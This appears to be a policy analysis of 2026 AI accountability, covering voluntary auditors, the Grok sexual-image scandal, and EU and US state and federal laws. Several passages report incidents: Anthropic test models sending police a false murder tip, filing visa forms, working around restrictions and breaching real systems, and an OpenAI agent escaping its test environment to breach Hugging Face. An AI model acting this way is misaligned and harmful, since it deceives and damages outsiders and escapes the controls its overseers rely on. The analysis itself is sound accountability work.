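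Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo too may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI had set out in September what it wanted from outside assessors, and Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that this included time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is reasonable if attackers could exploit a flaw, but less so if a finding is merely embarrassing. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but points out that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

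### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House in September, agreeing to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the other deadlines. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

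The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet them by signing a contract on December 31. Companies choose and pay their AI auditors, as they do their financial auditors, but financial auditors must follow standards set by law and can be punished for ignoring them. The AI auditors may begin work before anyone has agreed what they should check. The accord's main advantage over the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that it extends outside scrutiny to companies that have shown less interest in it.

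Measured against Bovens's definition of accountability, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Questions | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, which Anthropic can withdraw | METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove evidence | Publicity; Anthropic decides what to change |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within limits that OpenAI agrees | Assessors publish, subject to redactions and possible delays | Publicity; OpenAI's executives and board decide what to change |
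| Auditors under the White House accord | Terms not yet settled | No deadline for findings | None specified beyond a board committee's review |

Publicity can hurt a company. NPR reported that METR's findings on Anthropic had led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But none of these arrangements lets an outsider delay a release or fine a company. That power has to come from governments, and some have begun to write frameworks into law.

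Affected people have no role in Anthropic's policy, in Transluce's published terms or in the White House's list of commitments. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have significant experience testing for dangerous abilities, which makes sense for judging a test but excludes a tenants' group or a hospital. Only staff can use the company's channel for reporting breaches. People without technical training could still help decide when an expert review is needed. Anthropic already allows its trust to request an outside review, and it could give the same right to an association of hospitals, which could make the request without seeing any secrets.

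## Two harms of 2026 that one classification or the other missed

In January 2026, British and European regulators began investigating how Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexual images of real people without their consent. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during its tests and internal work. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

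Most frontier safety frameworks have no threshold for such images, and rules written around a product and its users are hard to apply to a developer's own tests. These two cases show that each classification has a gap, but not how often the gaps matter or which does more damage. Anyone on X could see what Grok was producing, whereas the police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them. Counts of known incidents therefore probably miss more of the harm that starts inside companies, and outsiders cannot tell how much more.

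### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, users of X, a social network under the same ownership as Grok's developer, xAI, found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a flood of photorealistic fakes of women and children. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. The group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Minimal attire is a much wider category than illegal imagery, so the figures don't show how many people were victims, but they suggest that Grok was routinely undressing people.

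The people in the pictures could be hurt even if they never used Grok or X. Getting a post deleted might not help them much, because anyone could have saved a copy.

X at first emphasised its users' actions. PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026) quotes a 4 January statement in which X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a later defence that Grok refuses illegal requests and that any lapses may come from "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts".

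The users who typed these requests deserve blame, but only the company could change Grok for everyone. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped the tool from putting real people into revealing clothes. According to Taylor Wessing, there were reports that the change did not cover every way of using Grok, and that on 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Even so, X had made a substantial change within days of hearing from a regulator, so it is hard to argue that it could not have prevented the harm. Under the presumption a16z wants, in which users are liable for what their prompts produce, a victim would have had to pursue the account holders first.

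Someone who tested the image model alone might also have underestimated the danger, because X held photographs of many people, let strangers request alterations, and gave those strangers an audience for the results. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on where people use a model. In a longer supply chain, a developer might have the excuse that it doesn't know which landlords use its model. That excuse is weaker for xAI and X, which each had every opportunity to know what the other was doing.

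### Why regulators could reach X more easily than xAI

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such imagery spreading, and to take it down quickly (Ofcom, 2026). X owed these duties before anyone was hurt, so the law, though based on harm, applies before an injury occurs. In this case, however, Ofcom began to enforce it only after the images had spread.

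X had to answer to Ofcom, a forum with real power. Ofcom sent it legally binding demands for information, and Cress and McMahon (2026), in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, reported that a breach could cost the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. But a fair investigation is slow. In early February Ofcom was still gathering evidence, and it said such cases typically take months. Malaysia moved faster by restricting Grok nationwide (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026), but blocking the whole service also stops harmless use.

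Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains a limit on the investigation. Broadly, the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. xAI also offered Grok as a separate service, where users could make images without sharing them with other users. Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI for illegal images created that way. It could only consider whether xAI had broken a narrower rule that requires age checks on pornography.

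The same model could therefore make the same image in both places, but Ofcom could investigate only when the image appeared on X. The harm-based law applied to Musk's companies because one of them was a deployer. If X had bought its image tool from an unrelated developer, Ofcom could have questioned X in the same way but might not have questioned the developer. Gebru and colleagues warned the EU about this gap in 2023.

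Other rules partly filled the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, announced an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers both Grok's development and its deployment, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. From 6 February, creating or requesting such an image was also illegal in the UK, even without sharing it.

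The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. In June, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to give final approval to changes to the AI Act that ban nudifying tools and the use of AI to create images of child sexual abuse. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Grok case helped persuade legislators. The ban was part of a package that was meant mainly to simplify the Act and that postponed some of its other duties, so members who voted for the ban also voted to delay protection against other harms.

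A ban on a kind of tool combines the two classifications, because legislators started from an injury to particular people and then prohibited products for what they can do. This makes sense where a capability has few innocent uses, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor thought refusing to generate nudes was a worthwhile trade-off.

### Why a capability threshold would probably not have stopped Grok

xAI's frontier safety framework of August 2025 probably had no threshold for these images, since few such frameworks cover everyday harms at all. Nothing about capability-based classification requires this omission. "Can turn an ordinary photograph into a convincing nude of the person in it" describes an ability, and testers could check for it more easily than for help with a biological weapon. Companies leave it out because they usually reserve their thresholds for catastrophes, in which many people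 suffer from one event. Thousands of separate victims, each humiliated in front of friends and colleagues, never add up to an event of that kind. On Starr's individual scale, which values what happens to each person, the same harm would count for a great deal.

A developer could reply that its terms of use or its training cover sexual images, just as Anthropic left bias to other work. This division is reasonable if someone can also stop a release under the other policy. Which policy covers a harm matters because a company has said in advance what it will do if it crosses one of its own thresholds, but it usually blames a breach of its terms of use on a customer.

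### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models submitted forms they should not have or worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

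On 18 July, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police site for tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as someone who might know something about a case. Philadelphia's police identified themselves as the department involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote of seeing "someone matching the description", although the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

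Bot Mutiny, a small news site, also quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was instructed not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but was not forbidden to submit forms. Headlines about an AI that lied to the police make the model sound like the culprit, the effect that Bender, Gebru and their colleagues complained about. But people at Anthropic chose to send the model to random live websites, and their instructions left it free to contact whoever ran them.

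The tip did very little damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it ended up as spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide, since unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

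Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic described the impact of all the cases it had found so far as minimal. The police and State Department accounts are consistent with this, but nobody can check it for the organisations that remain unnamed.

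### Seventy-two days to notice, nine to tell

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it was unacceptable. By the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Model sends the tip | 0 |
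| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

A rule requiring Anthropic to report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened only the nine days between discovery and report, and the police would still have waited more than ten weeks. Most of the delay came from a failure to notice what the model was doing, so a duty to check the records of any test that touches other people's websites would be more useful. The delay was longer still for the visa application filed in May, which Anthropic reported to the State Department on 8 October.

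Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, added a check for future tests and began adjusting its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of action. That probably makes some tests less realistic, so the company accepted a real drawback. Anthropic itself chose the remedy and will judge when the monitoring is good enough.

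### What Anthropic owed the police

Anthropic does not seem to have had a clear legal duty to Philadelphia's police. Laws against false reports generally punish people who know their report is untrue, and nobody appears to have known about this tip until September. The main US hacking law similarly requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own, according to legal experts who spoke to Bloomberg, as summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that under current law, nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

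The police could in principle have sued Anthropic for carelessness, but they had hardly any loss to recover. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts already have a suitable framework in the law on ultrahazardous activities. Under that law, someone who does something exceptionally dangerous pays for the harm even if they were careful. This could help a company whose computers a model broke into. It would do little for the police, because they would still have to prove harm. A court would also be unlikely to call filling in web forms exceptionally dangerous.

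The missing element here differs from the one in the tenant case. Mary Louis faced two companies that each attributed the decision to the other. In Philadelphia, Anthropic alone had trained the model, written its instructions and run the test, and it admitted all this. The police could question Anthropic at their meeting, and they judged it publicly, but they had no obvious way to impose consequences beyond bad publicity.

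On the day of Anthropic's report, a White House task force told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the visa applications had prompted the task force's first "action". The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, but according to Aydogan, its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Members of Congress have proposed making developers liable for what their models do unintentionally, which would give such a warning more force.

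The two cases compare as follows:

| | Grok's images | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt | Real people, including children, whether or not they used Grok | Hardly anyone, by luck and a spam filter |
| Place in capability-based classification | Possible, but probably missing from xAI's framework | None, because filling in a form takes no dangerous ability |
| Place in harm-based classification | Clear for images on X, doubtful for images from the separate service | Only if the scheme covers a developer's own tests and counts near misses |
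| Who had to answer | X to Ofcom; X and xAI to the data protection regulator | Anthropic to the police, with no clear legal duty |
| What followed | Partial restrictions, investigations and an EU ban | Changes that Anthropic chose and a federal demand without stated penalties |

The tip fell outside both classifications. A harm-based scheme could include it by collecting near misses, as aviation regulators do, since the next false tip might reach a detective. But the developer would have to report it, because no one else, including the police, knew there was anything to record.

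### When the test itself does the harm

Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the tip, so the harm came from internal use of a released model. Capability thresholds fit some earlier incidents better. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

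Cyber thresholds are meant to detect the ability to break into computers. A developer that finds this ability in a model can restrict internal use immediately, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, without waiting until a customer uses the model or someone is harmed. But Anthropic's models did the damage while the company was measuring that ability. The testing that Shevlane and colleagues recommended as a protection therefore carries its own risk, and a framework that tells staff what to do after a test comes too late to prevent harm during it.

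In a follow-up, Anthropic accepted that the models' actions were misaligned but said the models had kept to the exercises they were given. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may reassure customers more than the owners of nearby computers, who are exposed to the tests whether or not they use the product.

OpenAI had a worse incident the same month, when an agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro recounts that OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but did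 not plan to sue at that time. Hugging Face had the technical skill to notice the intruder but needed help to find out whose it was, and a small hospital might not have noticed it at all.

### Models that never leave the company

Internal use may soon matter more. According to Axios, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. "Many" is imprecise, and employees can be mistaken about their own models, but they are in the best position to judge them.

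A company that shares these doubts could sensibly keep a model internal permanently, but that would not make the model safe. Criminals cannot buy access to a model that has no customers, and a company can watch a few hundred colleagues more closely than millions of users. But in the July intrusions, Mythos 5 reached other people's systems before it had any customers.

Harm-based classification has difficulty with a model that a company keeps for its own research, because many duties attach to a product, a use and a deployer. Such a model has no buyer to complain about it and no screening company or landlord to regulate. Anyone it harms is an outsider, who may see a strange form or an intruder on a network with no clue to where it came from. The developer holds the records that would explain it.

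Capability-based classification fits better in principle, because a developer can apply a threshold as soon as it measures an ability. In practice, the developer usually does the measuring, and outsiders learn less about unreleased models, as Transluce's terms with OpenAI illustrate. If a law's duties begin at release, a developer can also put them off indefinitely by not releasing the model. It would lose sales but could still use the model to write its code and speed up its research.

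One remedy would be to require any developer that connects a model to someone else's systems to keep records of what the model does there, check them within days and tell anyone affected. The duty would apply whatever the model can do and whether or not it is for sale. It would have covered the false tip, the visa applications and the July intrusions. It would require little work for a test on a closed network and more for one on the open internet, roughly in line with the risk. It would still rely on the developer's own records, so a regulator would need the power to inspect them without waiting for an outsider to complain.

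## What current laws require before anyone is hurt

A company's legal duties before a model or a tenant score hurts someone depend largely on where it does business. The EU's AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised, covers both models and uses. In the United States, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decisions about people, such as who may rent a home. California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California does so through SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York through the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote.

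| Law and start date | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Before injury? | Who enforces it | What an affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Putting a model on the market, with extra duties for the most capable | Developer | Yes | European Commission | Nothing from the developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (December 2027 and August 2028) | A listed use, or a safety role in certain products | Provider and deployer | Yes | Mostly national regulators | An explanation of some decisions; can complain to a regulator |
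| EU ban on sexual images (2 December 2026) | Selling a tool made for such images or lacking safeguards, or using one to make them | Provider and deployer | Yes | National regulators or the Commission | Can complain to a regulator |
| EU Product Liability Directive (9 December 2026) | Harm from a defective product | Manufacturer, including software developers | No | Courts | Compensation and relevant evidence |
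| Colorado SB 26-189 (1 January 2027) | Software that materially influences an important decision about someone | Developer and deployer | Only documents and notices | State attorney general | An explanation, correction of data and human review |
| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Computation used in training, with extra duties for large companies | Developer | Yes | State attorney general | Nothing, but anyone can report an incident |
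| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Same as California | Developer | Yes | Financial regulator and attorney general | Nothing, but anyone can report an incident |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The government's view of a model | Developer | Yes | Commerce Department | Nothing |

### Europe's duties on models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, give customers the information they need to build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, guard the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

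For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, which no evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can do.

The Act covers unreleased models less well. Its current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research may therefore have very few obligations to the Commission.

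### The delay for high-risk uses

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before most of those rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by a year to 2 August 2028.

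The European Union said it postponed the date because technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their regulators, and keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly. Without standards, a company may know that its system must be accurate but not which tests would satisfy a regulator.

For some people, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the rules until its provider significantly changes its design. A screening company could launch a score in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Of these systems, only those intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, in August 2030.

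Private tenant screening is also missing from the list of high-risk uses. A score of an applicant's creditworthiness would probably count, because the list includes credit scoring and the Act's introduction mentions that such scores affect housing. A score based only on eviction records might not count.

Once the rules apply, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs to comply. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to disclose the system's known limitations and ways of failing, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Gebru and colleagues objected to a similar exemption in 2023, and a disclaimer in a manual could secure either one.

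### A ban that depends on safeguards

The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers general image tools too, although earlier drafts and headlines called it a ban on "nudifier" apps. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for such images, or one whose design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

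The ability to make the images is therefore not illegal in itself. The regulation's introduction states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. A regulator has to consider both what the tool can do and what the company did to limit misuse, such as filtering requests, blocking outputs and responding to reports. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a shop that uses a poorly protected image tool for its catalogue does not violate it.

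The same regulation makes it easier to question a group of companies together. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's developer, and systems built into very large online platforms. In a case like Grok's, where Ofcom had little power over xAI, the AI Office should be able to question both X and xAI, inspect their premises and order them to keep evidence.

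### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. If two companies are liable, either can be made to pay the full amount. This is called joint and several liability, and a16z opposes it.

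The directive also makes it easier for victims to get evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. A duty that applies before anyone is hurt can therefore help a victim win a later claim, which is broadly consistent with Shavell's argument for using regulation and liability together.

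The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count on their own, so a rejected tenant would usually get nothing. A patient injured because an AI-assisted attack closed a hospital could claim, but would have to persuade a court that the model was defective. It is far from certain that a court would agree if the model did what the criminal wanted. The hospital could not claim, because only individuals can.

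### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which BSA praised, was the leading American attempt to regulate high-risk uses before they caused harm, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, before its planned start date of 30 June (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

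The new law drops the most demanding duties. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the 2024 Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care and provided for risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the replacement as a system of notices and limited consumer rights. The new law does not require a screening company to check its scores for errors before selling them.

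Developers still have to tell deployers what their software is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are, and to notify them of important changes. Both have to keep records for three years. In Colorado's terms, the screening company is a developer and the landlord is a deployer. The company that trained the underlying model has no duties if it did not actually know that the screening company was building the model into its service, which gives model developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

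Applicants keep more than a right to notice. If Mary Louis applied for a home in Colorado in 2027, the landlord would have to tell her that it used automated screening, though a public notice would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the decision and the score's role in it, and explain how to find out which product it used and where the data came from. She could have false information such as a stranger's debt corrected, but not the score itself.

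She could also ask for a review by someone with the authority to overturn the decision, who would have to consider the evidence and could not simply default to the score. The answer she got in Massachusetts would break Colorado's new law unless a review was not "commercially reasonable", an exception the attorney general or a court will have to interpret. The landlord can also rent the home to someone else while she waits for the review.

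If the landlord ignored her, she could not sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must give most violators 60 days to correct the problem before acting. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time. Millions of Colorado residents apply for homes, jobs, loans and insurance, so most violations will probably go unpunished.

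She could still use older laws. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in many tenant-screening reports, and state law forbids discrimination. If she sued for discrimination, the court would divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. Neither could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, which rules out one of the contract terms that Cobbe and colleagues criticised.

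### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a frontier safety framework with capability thresholds, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

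The law makes companies' voluntary thresholds enforceable but does not specify what they should be. A developer that ignores its own framework can face a fine, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Such a rule would easily accommodate Anthropic's loosening of its commitments in February 2026. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that current law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

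The law's coverage of internal use is one of its better features. A large developer's framework has to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The developer also has to send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities. A developer can remove sensitive details from what it publishes, but it has to describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence would still exist if a court later needed it.

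The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what people fear from hacking. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model step by step while it breaks into a hospital, the attack falls outside that part of the definition.

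Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if they involve a death, an injury or a full catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July intrusion by OpenAI's agent and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The false tip to Philadelphia's police would not have counted either. Supporters of before-the-fact duties want early warnings from harmless incidents, but the law lets developers keep most of them to themselves.

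By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public record of a fine under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes California as still deciding how to implement the law. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether companies are complying. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks, emergency shutdown powers and wider incident reporting.

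### New York's version

New York copied much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophe and its coverage of internal use. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December and the negotiated changes on 27 March 2026. The original would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include that ban.

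It is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator can require further kinds of reports without a new statute, so it could close the gap that the July intrusion exposed.

Large developers will also need to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

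AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law based on safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Federal power without a federal statute

The toughest American action against an AI model in 2026 relied on laws not written for AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that a June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic re-released them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

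Export controls are meant to keep foreign parties from obtaining sensitive technology. By using them against Anthropic, the government showed that it could act on a capability before anyone was hurt, and faster than Ofcom could finish an investigation. Unlike a voluntary threshold, this also gave a developer something to fear.

But this kind of power lets officials hold a developer accountable without having to answer to anyone else. A developer cannot easily prepare for a standard it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether the government stopped a dangerous model or treated one company unfairly. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) suggests that this secrecy continued months later. A statute could let officials act just as quickly while requiring published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of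 appeal.

### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three such statutes. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could stop a dangerous model but would have no fixed standard for judging one, so a developer might learn what was prohibited only after doing it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The developer would have to make its case first, as medicine law requires. If approval applies only to release, the bill would not cover models that a company keeps for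 internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would involve the government most directly in developers' work. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see models before release, and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

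The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not have to prove intent. That would probably help a company in Hugging Face's position more than it would help Philadelphia's police, who had almost no losses to claim.

### Has the law favoured capabilities over uses?

In Europe, the timing of the AI Act seems to support the critics, because its duties on general-purpose models started on time while those on high-risk uses were delayed. However, the first parts of the Act to apply were eight bans on particular practices, such as social scoring. The European Commission dates these bans to February 2025, six months before the duties on models.

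At least some of the delay occurred because the standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had a code of practice to follow from July 2025. A critic could reasonably ask why the code was ready first, and whether officials had put more effort into models. Neither the sequence of dates nor the EU's own list of reasons is enough to settle those questions.

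American states have weakened both their laws on automated decisions and their laws on AI models. Colorado abandoned its duty of care and impact assessments for automated decisions. California replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with a law based on disclosure, and New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. In each case, the remaining duties are mostly to publish, notify or report. Opposition to costly obligations explains this pattern better than competition between the two kinds of law, particularly since California's work on models could hardly have taken time from Colorado's legislature.

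The imbalance is clearest at the federal level, where both the June intervention and the three main bills concern advanced models. Older federal laws on credit reports and discrimination already protect tenants. Still, federal policy supports the view that attention to capabilities has displaced attention to present harms better than Colorado policy does.

The two kinds of law also give different rights to the people affected. A rejected rental applicant in Colorado will have some rights against the landlord. But if a cyberattack stops a patient's treatment, California's and New York's frontier laws give her no rights against the developer of the model the attacker used. She can report the incident to the state if she learns which model it was.
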